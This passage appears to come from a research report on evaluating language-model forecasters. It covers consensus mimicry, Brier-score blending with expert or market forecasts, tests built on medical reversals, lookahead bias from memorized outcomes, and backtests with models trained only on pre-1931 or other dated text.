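Giving copies of one model different prompts is a cheaper but less reliable way to make them more independent. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, and the correlation between them fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no detectable loss of accuracy. Making the copies' answers more random reduced the correlation by about as much but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) tried prompts meant to make GPT-5 and a smaller version complement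 human forecasters, for instance by asking for contrarian reasoning. The correlation with human errors turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. Because random answers also lower the correlation, the planner should keep a new prompt only if it improves the combined forecast's Brier score on resolved questions that she did not use to choose the prompt.

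## Testing whether a model only repeats the consensus

Models that share a mistake may have learned it from the experts whose opinion the planner would use to score them. Suppose experts give each event in a large set a 10% chance, but 30% of the events will happen. One model copies the experts' 10% and another forecasts 30%.

| | Copies the experts (10%) | Says 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Score against the experts' figure | 0 | 0.04 |
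| Expected score against outcomes | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Suppose the experts give each event a 10% chance when the true chance is 30%. Scored against the experts' figure, a model that copies them has no error, while a model that correctly forecasts 30% has a squared error of (0.30 − 0.10)² = 0.04 per question. Scored against outcomes, the copier's expected error is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25, and the better model's is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Scoring against the experts therefore ranks the worse model first. With outcomes for about 165 independent questions, the planner would have an 80% chance of detecting the real difference, but she has no outcomes for 2045.

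The copier's behavior is consensus mimicry, which means reproducing prevailing expert or public opinion without an independent assessment of the question.

### Three routes to the same answer

A model that forecasts the same 10% as the experts may have absorbed their opinion from its training text, found the figure in a search or in its prompt, or worked through the evidence and reached 10% independently. The planner cannot tell which from the number alone. The consensus is usually hard to beat, so a copied figure is often a good one. Copying does no harm if she only wants the best available figure and the consensus is right, but it misleads her if she takes the model's agreement as a second opinion.

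A model's forecasts sometimes match the market so closely that it is clearly copying. The Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5, with market forecasts in its prompt, submitted exactly the supplied figure on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point of it. The Prophet Arena benchmark also puts market data in the prompt, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models stayed close to the market. But closeness to the market price alone doesn't show how a system reached its forecast. As Dominus points out, outside teams that enter ForecastBench don't publish their prompts, so their systems may have used the supplied price, looked up a newer one or reached a similar figure by reasoning.

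### Hiding the consensus

The planner can ask each question twice in separate sessions, once with the consensus in the prompt and once without it. ForecastBench does this with its own baseline models, and Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs. Without the market price, the models scored 51.5 on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. With the price they scored 68.1, so almost all of their apparent skill on market questions came from the price. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

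Hiding the consensus from a model that can search takes some care. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) had to withhold 6.5% of its search results because they showed the market price. Such filters let through news stories that quote specialists, and they can't remove an opinion the model learned in training. The test therefore measures only how much the model depends on the supplied figure.

Seeing the consensus can make a model more accurate but less useful. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) gave 4,974 resolved questions to four open models that couldn't search. Each question had an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The researchers hid this forecast in one version of the question and showed it in the other.

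| | Forecast hidden | Forecast shown |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own Brier score | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| Correlation with the existing forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Average distance from it, in percentage points | 12.6 | 7.2 |
| Possible gain from combining the two (Brier score) | 0.0015 | 0.0007 |

Judged alone, the models' forecasts were better when the models had seen the specialists' estimate. But those forecasts added only half as much to the estimate, so a planner who already had it would have been better off with forecasts made without it.

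An evaluator should record the model's forecast before showing it the consensus. Seeing the consensus afterward may still improve the model's forecast. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on which words companies would say in earnings calls, and found that models gave better-calibrated forecasts when asked to evaluate the market's probability as a baseline.

### Inserting a false consensus

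The planner can also invent a consensus and measure how far it moves the model's forecast. In one fresh session she says that most specialists put the chance of a nuclear test by 2045 at 10%, and in another she says 60%. If the model answers 25% and 45%, its forecast has moved 20 points in response to a 50-point change in the stated opinion. The ratio of the two, 0.4, measures the consensus's pull on the model, which would be 0 if the model ignored the consensus and 1 if it simply copied it. She should repeat the test with the same figures attributed to an anonymous web poll. If the pull is just as strong, the model is responding to the number rather than to the expertise of its supposed source.

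A model should be pulled somewhat towards the consensus, because specialists' opinions are evidence. How far depends on how much the specialists know that the model doesn't, and only outcomes can settle that. Tao and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast the same questions with the real market price hidden and then, in a trading exercise, with the price in view. When it saw the price, it kept about half of its disagreement with the market, and its Brier score improved by 0.018. That score was still 0.010 worse than the market's, so the model would have done better on these questions to move all the way to the market price.

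*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters forecast companies' next quarterly earnings per share. In one version, the models read the company's report and the analysts' average forecast, then gave their own figure. In the other, which tied them more closely to the analysts, they started from the average and gave an adjustment to it. The second version put 59.5% of forecasts within the range of the analysts' own, compared with 41.1% for the first, but its errors against the earnings later reported were larger. Grading by resemblance to the analysts would have favored the less accurate version. This is only indirect evidence about how models respond to a false consensus, because the two versions asked for different kinds of answer and the analysts' average was genuine.

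A model can seem to predict experts by repeating what they said last time. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) cites work in which a model reproduced answers to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll on the economy, more accurately when its prompt included the median answers from earlier rounds. This is another reason to compare the model with the specialists' 2026 estimates when scoring it against the 2030 panel.

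### Comparing the model with a copier

On questions that have resolved, an evaluator can enter a program that only submits the consensus. On ForecastBench, Dominus found that 204 of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard scored no better than such a program. In a stricter test of 527 forecasters, 442 were significantly worse than the market price. The superforecasters' median was 4.7 index points above the program's score, but they had also seen the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

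A program that only looked up the latest price would beat the copier without making any independent judgment. The prices in ForecastBench's prompts are usually ten days old when the forecasts are due. On 3,175 questions, those prices had a Brier score of 0.084, while prices from the due date scored 0.077. The baseline should therefore be the most recent consensus the forecaster could have found.

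A model without search should be compared with the consensus at its knowledge cutoff. Douven made that comparison on 208 Manifold questions, using the market price from August 2025, the latest cutoff among the 15 models he tested. The models' average forecast had twice the Brier score of that price, so the market's advantage wasn't just newer information. Any outcomes in the models' training data would have narrowed the gap.

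### Scoring only the disagreements

A model that matches the consensus on 90 questions and departs from it on ten will get nearly the same overall score as one that matches it on all 100, whether the ten departures are good or bad. Scoring those ten separately shows whether they improved on the consensus. The planner still needs as many disagreements for a reliable result, because questions with identical answers add nothing to the comparison. She should also choose the minimum difference that counts as a disagreement before she sees the outcomes.

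Tao and colleagues tested four models on Polymarket and Kalshi questions from September 2026 that were due to close within 14 days. The models had been released before then and read the same saved search results, but did not see the market prices. Whenever a model's forecast differed from the price by more than five percentage points, the researchers simulated a $1 bet on the model's side. Bets sold at the next forecast, usually two days later, lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, and the loss was statistically significant for three of the four models. Prices tended to move away from the model's forecast. Bets held until the question resolved lost 4 to 6 cents per dollar, which could have been chance.

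When the models and the market disagreed, sometimes the models were right and sometimes the market was. All four models had read that the Panama Canal's limits allowed at most 226 ships a week, but three of them still gave probabilities of 43% to 60% that more than 225 would pass through, while the market probability was 6%. The models were right about whether a review score would exceed 90. They raised their forecasts sharply once early scores above that level appeared, while the market stayed below 50%.

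A model's disagreement with the consensus is more promising when the consensus forecast is uncertain. Lee and colleagues found that models were most competitive with the market when its price was near 50%, and Dominus found the same pattern on ForecastBench. But half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves a model little room to improve on the market. An average over all questions can therefore hide a model's useful contribution on the uncertain ones.

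### Estimating how much weight the model deserves

A regression uses the size of each disagreement as well as its direction. Let g be the consensus forecast, f the model's forecast and y the outcome. A blend of the two is g + λ(f − g), where a weight λ of 0 gives the consensus and a weight of 1 gives the model. Write d for the disagreement f − g and e for the error of the consensus, g − y. The blend's expected Brier score is

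E[(e + λd)²] = E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²].

The blend's expected score is lowest when λ = −E[de]/E[d²], which improves on the consensus alone by E[de]²/E[d²]. In the example with experts at 10% and a model at 30%, d is always 0.2 and e averages −0.2, so the model gets a weight of 1 and improves the score by 0.04. A model that departed from the consensus at random would get a weight of 0, because its disagreements would be unrelated to the errors of the consensus. If a model copies the consensus, d is always zero and the weight does not affect the blend.

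*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) estimated these weights for a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents search the news and forecast independently. A supervising agent then runs more searches to settle their disagreements, and a statistical correction moves the resulting probability away from 50%. The researchers required the weights on the system and the market to be non-negative and add up to 1.

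| | Liquid markets | ForecastBench market questions |
|---|---|---|
| System's Brier score | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| Market's Brier score | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Blend's Brier score | 0.106 | 0.079 |
| Weight on the system | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 95% interval for that weight | 0.12 to 0.47 | 0.42 to 1.00 |

The liquid-market result is good evidence that a forecaster less accurate than a strong consensus can still improve it. The result covers 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts on five dates for each. The five forecasts for each market share one outcome, so the 1,610 forecasts amount to fewer than 1,610 independent cases.

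On ForecastBench, adding the market price did not improve the system's forecasts, but this is limited evidence that they were independent of the market. The test used only 76 questions, and the interval for the market's weight reached 0.58. The system's score of 0.075 also matches that of the version with the market price in its prompt, while the version without it scored 0.085. The price may therefore have added nothing in the regression because the forecasts already incorporated it. A score of 0.085 is still better than the market's, but 76 questions are too few to establish a lead of that size.

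The same researchers also scored forecasts on 1,750 open market questions by their squared distance from the current price, much as ForecastBench does. The system scored 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it. On the real outcomes of 64 closed markets, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Both methods ranked the two versions correctly, but only the scores on real outcomes showed that the version without search was worse than always answering 50%.

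Tiwari and colleagues estimated weights on a larger and more varied set of questions. They used the forecasts their models had made without seeing the consensus and, for each new question, fitted the weights only on questions that had already resolved. They also corrected the existing forecasts for past miscalibration, so that gains from recalibration alone would not be attributed to the models. The best single model had a Brier score of 0.0946, compared with 0.0757 for the corrected forecasts. Combining all the models with the existing forecasts gave 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

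The models added most where few people had taken part. Their combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. A later set of 1,173 questions gave a similar overall gain of 0.0023, but the interval included zero (−0.0004 to 0.0049), so it doesn't confirm the main result.

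*ForecastGym* is less encouraging. On its 144 resolved questions, the market's final Brier score was 0.176 and the average of the four models scored 0.219. A blend with a weight of 0.2 on the models scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone. The scores that Tao and colleagues give imply that the best weight on the models is about −0.1 for the last forecast on each question and close to zero over all forecasts. For the largest gaps, they attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public information the models hadn't received as to misreading. The models' weight might therefore rise with better search, as the AIA Forecaster's result on liquid markets also suggests.

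### When no market corrects the consensus

The planner can hide the consensus from the model or insert a false one on the 2045 question itself, since neither test needs an outcome. These tests measure how strongly the model's answer depends on stated opinion. To learn whether the model is more accurate than that opinion when the two differ, she has to rely on the copier comparison, the scored disagreements and the regression, which all use resolved questions.

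On those questions, forecasters usually had a chance to correct the consensus. A trader who knew that a price was wrong could profit within weeks, and news kept arriving until the question resolved. Specialists who are wrong about 2045 may face no consequences for nineteen years. Their errors could therefore be larger than a market's, and a good model could help more. The higher weight that Tiwari and colleagues found in thinly traded markets is consistent with this idea, but the questions in those markets also resolved.

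The model may become less independent of the specialists at the same time. For questions about 2045, models may all rely on the same few texts, which include the specialists' writing, so a forecast may contain the specialists' errors even when the prompt doesn't mention them. If the model and the specialists agree for that reason, the regression has no disagreement to use.

If the model and the specialists disagree, the planner doesn't know how much weight to give each. Suppose her model's forecast is 35% and the specialists' is 15%. If she gave the model a weight of a third, as the AIA Forecaster had on liquid markets, the blend would be about 22%. But the right weight could be close to 1 if the model's forecast reflected something the specialists overlooked, or 0 if it rested on a misreading of the evidence. She can narrow this down a little by estimating the weight separately for questions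 with few forecasters, longer horizons and a consensus that had barely moved for months. Even on those questions, copying the consensus will usually do little harm because it is usually close to right. Copying does the most harm when specialists are confidently wrong, and an ordinary set of resolved questions contains few such cases.

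## Testing on episodes where expert consensus was wrong

An evaluator can build a test from past questions on which experts were confident, deliberately including some that they got wrong. The test measures whether a model can tell, from the evidence available at the time, which expert opinions deserved more doubt.

### Building the set

The evaluator could build the test in five steps:

1. Choose the questions by a rule that ignores how they ended, such as every trial of an established treatment in certain journals.
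2. Record what experts believed, using guidelines, surveys or market prices from before the outcome.
3. Set a date for each question and gather the evidence that was public by then.
4. Write the question as someone would have asked it on that date.
5. Keep the questions on which the experts were right, or a random sample of them, as controls.

Medicine supplies many suitable questions, because doctors often adopt a practice before anyone has tested it properly. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 randomized trials and found 396 medical reversals, meaning established practices that proved no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. Another 1,229 trials of established practices had positive or inconclusive results, so about 24% of all trials of established practices led to a reversal.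 The evaluator can take controls from the positive trials. The reversal rate varies by field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers oncology journals, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

The second step is the weak point of this source, because a guideline that recommends a treatment doesn't give a probability that it works. Market prices do give probabilities, and *Hindcast* pairs each past question with the Polymarket price at the time from which the model must forecast. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also left usable records, such as its low forecasts for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its other resolved questions could serve as controls.

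For the third step, *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a prompt that makes the model list every fact it uses and the date each one first became public. The evaluator can check those dates, but not any knowledge the model leaves off the list.

Controls should come from the same source as the failures. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) combined the medical reversals with claims from other collections. Among claims with the highest evidence grade, every false one was a reversal and every true one came from a US task force on community health. A program could have told true from false by writing style alone, so Tayebi Arasteh added true and false claims written to a single template.

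### Why the controls matter

Suppose experts gave an event a 10% chance in each of 100 independent episodes, and it happened in 20 of them. Calibrated experts would see 20 or more only about 0.2% of the time, so these experts were too confident and not merely unlucky. The table gives the Brier scores of four forecasters.

| Forecaster | Forecast on the 20 failures | Forecast on the 80 successes | Score on the 20 failures | Score on all 100 |
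|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian | 90% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Copier of the experts | 10% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Always the true frequency | 20% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Selective doubter | 40% | 8% | 0.36 | 0.08 |

If the test contained only the failures, the contrarian would look nearly perfect. On the full set it scores by far the worst, because it also rejected 80 sound opinions. The selective doubter scores best, even though it never puts the probability that the experts are wrong above 50%. Correcting the experts' general overconfidence, as the third forecaster does, improves the score by only 0.01, so nearly all of the doubter's advantage comes from identifying which opinions to doubt.

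The proportion of controls matters too. With one control for each failure, the contrarian and the copier would both score 0.41, and a model could improve on them by answering 50% every time. An evaluator who can't afford 80 controls can use 20 and count each of them four times. But this requires knowing how often the consensus fails, which a collection of failures alone can't show. (The COVID-19 and housing series in the study by Merrill and colleagues had the same limitation.)

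### What a careful forecaster could have seen

National stroke guidelines once recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. Herrera-Perez and colleagues trace the stockings' wide use to a trial published in 2000. In early 2009, an evaluator could have asked a forecaster whether a large ongoing trial would find fewer clots in stroke patients who wore them. The trial found similar rates, with clots in 10% of the 1,265 patients with stockings and 10.5% of the 1,262 without. Adverse events were more common with stockings (5% against 1%).

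A careful forecaster could have noticed that few trials had tested the stockings in people who had just had a stroke, so the guidelines went beyond their evidence. That justified more doubt than the guidelines expressed, but not a confident prediction that the stockings would fail. The forecaster couldn't have used the 24% rate of reversals, which comes from trials published up to 2017, so an evaluator who put it in the prompt would be leaking later information.

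A second case concerns women whose waters break a few weeks early, before labor begins. American and British professional bodies supported delivering the baby immediately from 34 weeks, mainly to prevent infection. In a trial published in January 2016, 2% of the 924 babies in the immediate-delivery group developed sepsis, compared with 3% of the 915 whose doctors waited. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.37), and the babies delivered immediately had more breathing problems.

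The forecaster could have calculated beforehand that the trial was likely to find "no significant benefit" even if the experts were right. If immediate delivery really lowered the rate of sepsis from 3% to 2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 28% chance of finding a significant difference. A later systematic review also found no clinically important difference in sepsis, which is better evidence that the consensus was wrong. The evaluator should decide in advance whether the question is about one trial's result or about whether the practice works.

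Hormone therapy after menopause is harder to turn into a question. It was among the most commonly prescribed treatments of the 1990s, but the trials found both risks and benefits, so "will it prove harmful?" has no single answer. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list a 2013 overview for this reversal, which includes follow-up from after the trials had stopped. An evaluator who dated the question just before that overview would be asking about results that were already public.

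### Models that know how the episodes ended

These results are all now in the medical literature, and current models were probably trained on them. The problem is worse for famous episodes, such as the discovery that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. The simplest remedy, telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date, works poorly.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, demonstrated this with questions that nobody could have answered at the time. They gave Llama 2 the openings of 1,000 company earnings calls from autumn 2019 and asked for the risks each company faced in 2020. Of the answers, 12.2% mentioned COVID-19, a name that did not yet exist. An instruction to consider only information available by the date of the call reduced this to 6.8%. The model also picked the winners of very close elections to the US House of Representatives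 70% to 80% of the time, although guessing should have been right about half the time. (Some of that accuracy could have come from the candidates' biographies, if their publisher updated them after the elections.)

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether nine newer models could ignore what they knew when answering 477 Metaculus questions. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the questions had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff, and the rest resolved after all of the cutoffs. Human forecasters had found the two sets about equally hard (Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243), so the models would have done equally well on both if the instruction had worked. But it removed only 48% of their advantage on the older questions. The reduction was 91% in business and only 33% in politics and geopolitics, the planner's subject.

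A comparison of two models makes it unlikely that the older questions were simply easier. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 resolved before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on them (0.136 against 0.204, where lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither could have known about. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the leak, since at least 98% of the explanations did not mention later events. Models trained to reason at length kept a larger advantage (0.086) than the others (0.064).

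Memory can also make forecasts worse. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested four frontier models' recall of 1,300 resolved Polymarket questions. For each new question, they looked at the ten most similar resolved ones. A model's squared error on the new question was about 0.10 higher if it had recalled five of the ten incorrectly rather than partly correctly. The increase was about 0.03 if it had recalled nothing about those five.

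Bhaskara and colleagues prompted the models to use their memories, so the study doesn't test whether a model can set those memories aside. For questions that were still open, they had to measure errors against market prices, which favors models that agree with the market. Still, the results suggest that a historical test can underrate a model as well as overrate it, because a false memory could make a model with good judgment look poor.

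Before scoring, the evaluator can at least check whether the model has memorized the outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes asking the model how an event turned out, with "unknown" as one of the options, and adding up the probability it gives to the other answers. A total near zero suggests that the model hasn't memorized the outcome. The evaluator could keep only the questions with totals near zero, but this would remove most of the famous failures of consensus.

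### Disguising and altering the episodes

Another remedy is to change the names and dates so that the model doesn't recognize the episode. But this can also remove context that a good forecast needs. Sarkar and Vafa point out that "slow and steady" on an earnings call might mean different things for a manufacturer and a technology company.

Disguising an episode often fails too, because models can still identify it. In the same study, GPT-4 could name the company in 70% of earnings calls after the researchers removed its name, and in 61% after they also removed references to its products. In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) disguised 38 real changes at organizations, such as software teams adopting AI assistants. At least one model identified the source of 37 of them.

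A model can recognize an organization without knowing what happened there, so Siddiqui and Perera strengthened most of the disguises and asked each model directly about the outcomes. They mixed in questions about changes that had never happened, to catch models that were only guessing. They then excluded 29 of roughly 400 pairings of a model with a change, mostly pairings involving published trials. Checking each model separately keeps many episodes that a stricter rule would discard.

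In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result. They replaced the names in five news stories, moved all the dates by up to 180 days, and had three models try to identify the events before releasing the questions. Restoring the real names and dates improved the tested models' probability scores by only one point out of 100. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments didn't depend on recognizing the events. However, the improvement would also be small if the models had recognized the altered stories, which included the US dispute over TikTok and President Trump's tariffs. Five stories are also too few to settle the matter.

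An evaluator can also change the outcome instead of hiding it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests training models on fictional documents that lead up to the opposite of what happened. If such documents were used in a test, a model that still predicted the real outcome would probably be relying on memory. But because the documents' writer invents the ending, the score would measure how well the model guesses that writer's intentions.

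Artificial cases avoid this difficulty if logic determines the best answer. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, wrote reports from 12 imaginary laboratories, some of which had recorded all their increases as decreases and vice versa. The model had to identify those laboratories by comparing experiments that two laboratories had both run. The best answer satisfied 23 of the 24 constraints, but another that satisfied 22 agreed better with familiar biology.

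Claude Opus 5 found the better-supported answer in only 27% of the 48 cases. When Zeevi and colleagues rewrote the reports so that biology favored neither answer, it succeeded in 79%. It solved 96% when they stated the constraints directly, so it could handle the logic. GPT-5.6 Sol improved much less, from 65% to 77%, which could have been chance. No model could have remembered the answers, and the results are good evidence that a model's expectations can outweigh the evidence in front of it. They are weaker evidence of a mistake, because a scientist might reasonably let well-established biology decide between two answers that are only one constraint apart.

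### Surprises after the model's release

The cleanest test uses results that were published after the model's release and surprised experts. Researchers don't have to disguise the episodes, and they can ask the experts for probabilities before the results arrive.

This kind of test takes time and many questions. If experts are calibrated when they say 5%, an evaluator needs about 600 questions to get 30 surprises. Fewer are needed where experts are less reliable. In the example with 100 episodes, suppose a model raises its forecast from 10% to 30% on ten of the failures and ten of the successes, and copies the experts on the rest. Its Brier score would be 0.024 better than that of a model that copied the experts on every episode, and an evaluator would need about 140 episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The three journals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched published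 roughly 150 trials of established practices a year, about 36 of which were reversals, so collecting 140 episodes would take almost a year. A test that compares several models can't start until the developers have released the last of them.

Sport produces outcomes faster but rarely has a confident consensus to overturn. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models on 104 matches. When all four picked the same result, they were right only about twice as often as they were wrong. The betting market gave even the heavy favorites only about an 81% chance, so an upset is weak evidence that the market was wrong.

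Few studies have compared models with experts on surprising results. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, came closest. They measured the probability that five open models assigned to the abstracts of more than two million papers published after the models' training. The models assigned lower probabilities to papers that a panel of 11 scientists had nominated as surprising. This suggests that the models had learned scientists' expectations, which they would need to do to mimic expert consensus. However, the models were small and old, and the probability of a text is not a forecast of a result.

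*SciPredict* (2026) tested how well models and human experts could predict experimental results in the natural sciences. Models were right 14% to 26% of the time and experts about 20%, but these figures don't separate the results that surprised the experts from the rest.

For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) ran new experiments whose results no model could have read. Five frontier models predicted how 288 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine-learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variance. Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimated large changes. When a score rose by two standard deviations, for example, Claude had typically predicted a rise of about 1.2.

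That comparison selects cases by their outcomes, and any forecaster with incomplete information will look too cautious on the largest outcomes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who explained 49% of the variance would have predicted a rise of only about 1.0 in those cases. Grouping cases by prediction instead shows that Claude was overestimating, since the actual change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations when it predicted a change of one. A test made up only of surprises would also make a model look too cautious, even if its forecasts were as good as the evidence allowed.

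A test on new surprises also covers only consensus failures that come to light soon after a model's release. The planner is more worried about an error that specialists could hold for nineteen years. Testing a model on an error that lasted that long requires a past episode, and the model's training text must stop before the episode began so that it doesn't include the outcome.

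## Backtesting with models trained only on old text

A model whose training text ends in 1930 can forecast events in 1960, and an evaluator can score its answers today. The training text doesn't contain the outcomes, so the evaluator doesn't have to disguise the questions or tell the model to ignore later events. The AI researcher Owain Evans proposed such "vintage" models in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, partly as a way to test forecasting methods. In one of his examples, a model trained on text up to 2019 receives news of the pandemic as it unfolds and forecasts the next six months.

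### The models so far

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford announced the largest such model, Talkie, in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). They trained it on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues followed in June 2026 with TypewriterLM (*A Language Model from 1913*). Almost 98% of its training text comes from books that Harvard's library digitized.

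Göttlich, Loibner and Voth built Ranke-4B, a family of models from Zurich, and in *History LLMs* they mention forecasting elections as one aim of such work. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) present ChronoGPT in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. ChronoGPT has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) |
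|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | Several dates from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| ChronoGPT | Each year from 1999 to 2024 | About 1.5 billion | 7 billion (1999) to about 70 billion (2024) |

All of these are tiny by current standards. Evans suggests that a modern model might need 50 trillion words, about 200 times as many as Talkie had.

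### What Talkie's surprisal experiment measured

A language model gives a probability to each token in a text, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, P. The text's surprisal is −log₂ P, measured in bits, so a text with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Dividing surprisal by the text's length in bytes (roughly, characters) makes long and short texts comparable.

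Levine and colleagues calculated Talkie's surprisal for nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged it by decade. Surprisal rose after 1930, most sharply in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. They present this as an early attempt to understand how well the model anticipates the future.

It is tempting to read the curve as foresight fading with distance, but surprisal is not a forecast. It combines the chance of the event with the chance of the words that describe it:

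−log₂ P(text) = −log₂ P(event) − log₂ P(wording | event).

The second term is usually much larger. In a similar test by Luo and colleagues, Talkie's surprisal rose from 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff to 1.61 for later ones, an increase of 47 bits for a 100-byte description. If the model gave an event a one-in-a-thousand chance, the event itself would account for only 10 bits. The later events would have to be more than 100 trillion times less likely than the earlier ones for likelihood to explain the whole increase.

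Unfamiliar vocabulary probably explains much of the rise. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and compared old and new words in matching sentences. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the newer words, so one ten-letter word could add 31 bits. Memorization also contributes, since Talkie's training text included accounts of many of the events before 1931.

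Mr. Chatterbox is a much weaker model, with 340 million parameters, trained on Victorian books. It could correctly recall and date only one of 492 events from before its cutoff, yet its surprisal rose by 35% for later events, nearly as much as Talkie's 41%. Because the model had so little knowledge of the nineteenth century, this rise is unlikely to reflect informed expectations about the twentieth.

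The list also contains only events that happened. Suppose 40 of 100 possible events occur. One model gives every event a 90% chance, while another gives 60% to the events that occur and 15% to the rest. Ignoring surprisal due to wording, the first model looks better on the 40 events, with an average surprisal of 0.15 bits against the second's 0.74. Over all 100 events, the second model is better, with a Brier score of 0.08 against the first's 0.49.

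Even the level stretch after the 1960s is hard to interpret, because it may reflect only that descriptions of 1970 and 2000 contain about the same number of words and names missing from Talkie's training text.

Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* criticizes the announcement for claiming predictive ability without reproducible evidence. Luo and colleagues did reproduce the rise in Talkie and other historical models, using a different list of events. Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed roughly level over the same years, which suggests that the cutoff causes the rise. The criticism of the forecasting claim is fair, though Levine and colleagues promise better tests of how accuracy falls at longer horizons.

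### A test with dated questions

A proper backtest would ask for probabilities and include things that didn't happen. With a model whose text ends in 1930, it could work like this:

1. Take the subjects from a list made at the time, such as every colony in a 1930 yearbook. The colonies that stayed colonies then enter the test automatically.
2. Ask the same question about each one, in the language of 1930, with several deadlines: will it be independent by the end of 1935, 1940, 1950 and 1960?
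3. Compare the probabilities the model gives to the answers "yes" and "no", and use P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)] as its forecast. The wording of the question no longer counts, because the model is given it. Some models favor "yes" whatever the question, so also ask whether the place will still be a colony.
4. Calculate what simple rules would have said in 1930. One rule predicts no change, and another uses the rate at which colonies became independent between 1900 and 1930.
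5. Score every forecast with the Brier score, or with the CRPS if the question asks for a number, and report each horizon separately.

Some subjects, such as wars, have no complete list of cases. The evaluator could match each war that broke out with a similar pair of countries that had a dispute in 1930 but stayed at peace. As with the controls for failures of consensus, the evaluator then has to give the peaceful pairs more weight in the score.

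An evaluator could use the latest version of Ranke-4B to try a question close to the planner's own. The model's training text ends in 1946, when only the United States had tested an atomic bomb. The evaluator could ask whether each other country would test one by the end of 1965, which is also nineteen years ahead. Four countries did: the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test like this. Luo and colleagues mention retrospective forecasting only as a future direction.

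The closest work tests ChronoGPT, but only on forecasts one day ahead. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) asked a chat version whether each news headline was good or bad for a company's share price. For each year from 2007 to 2023, they used the model whose training text ended the year before. A simulated portfolio that bought on good news and sold on bad news had a Sharpe ratio (its return relative to its volatility) of 0.95. Portfolios based on two larger models, which might have been trained on text about the outcomes, had ratios of 1.53 and 1.76. He, Lv and colleagues conclude that at least 54% of the apparent predictability remains without leakage.

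They also gave each version the names of three successive US presidents and asked for the next one. No version named a president elected after its cutoff, which they took as a sign that nothing had leaked. But poor forecasting would produce the same result. The 1999 version, for example, named Bill Clinton as the president who took office in 2001, though the Constitution barred him from a third term. A better forecaster would sometimes be right without any leakage, so this test will become harder to interpret as the models improve.

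### Later facts in old documents

Talkie's builders tried to remove later text with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases, but some got through. When the model was asked who was president in 1936, its answer included Franklin Roosevelt's name and a list of New Deal laws. The model also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, all of which would help it answer questions about 1960.

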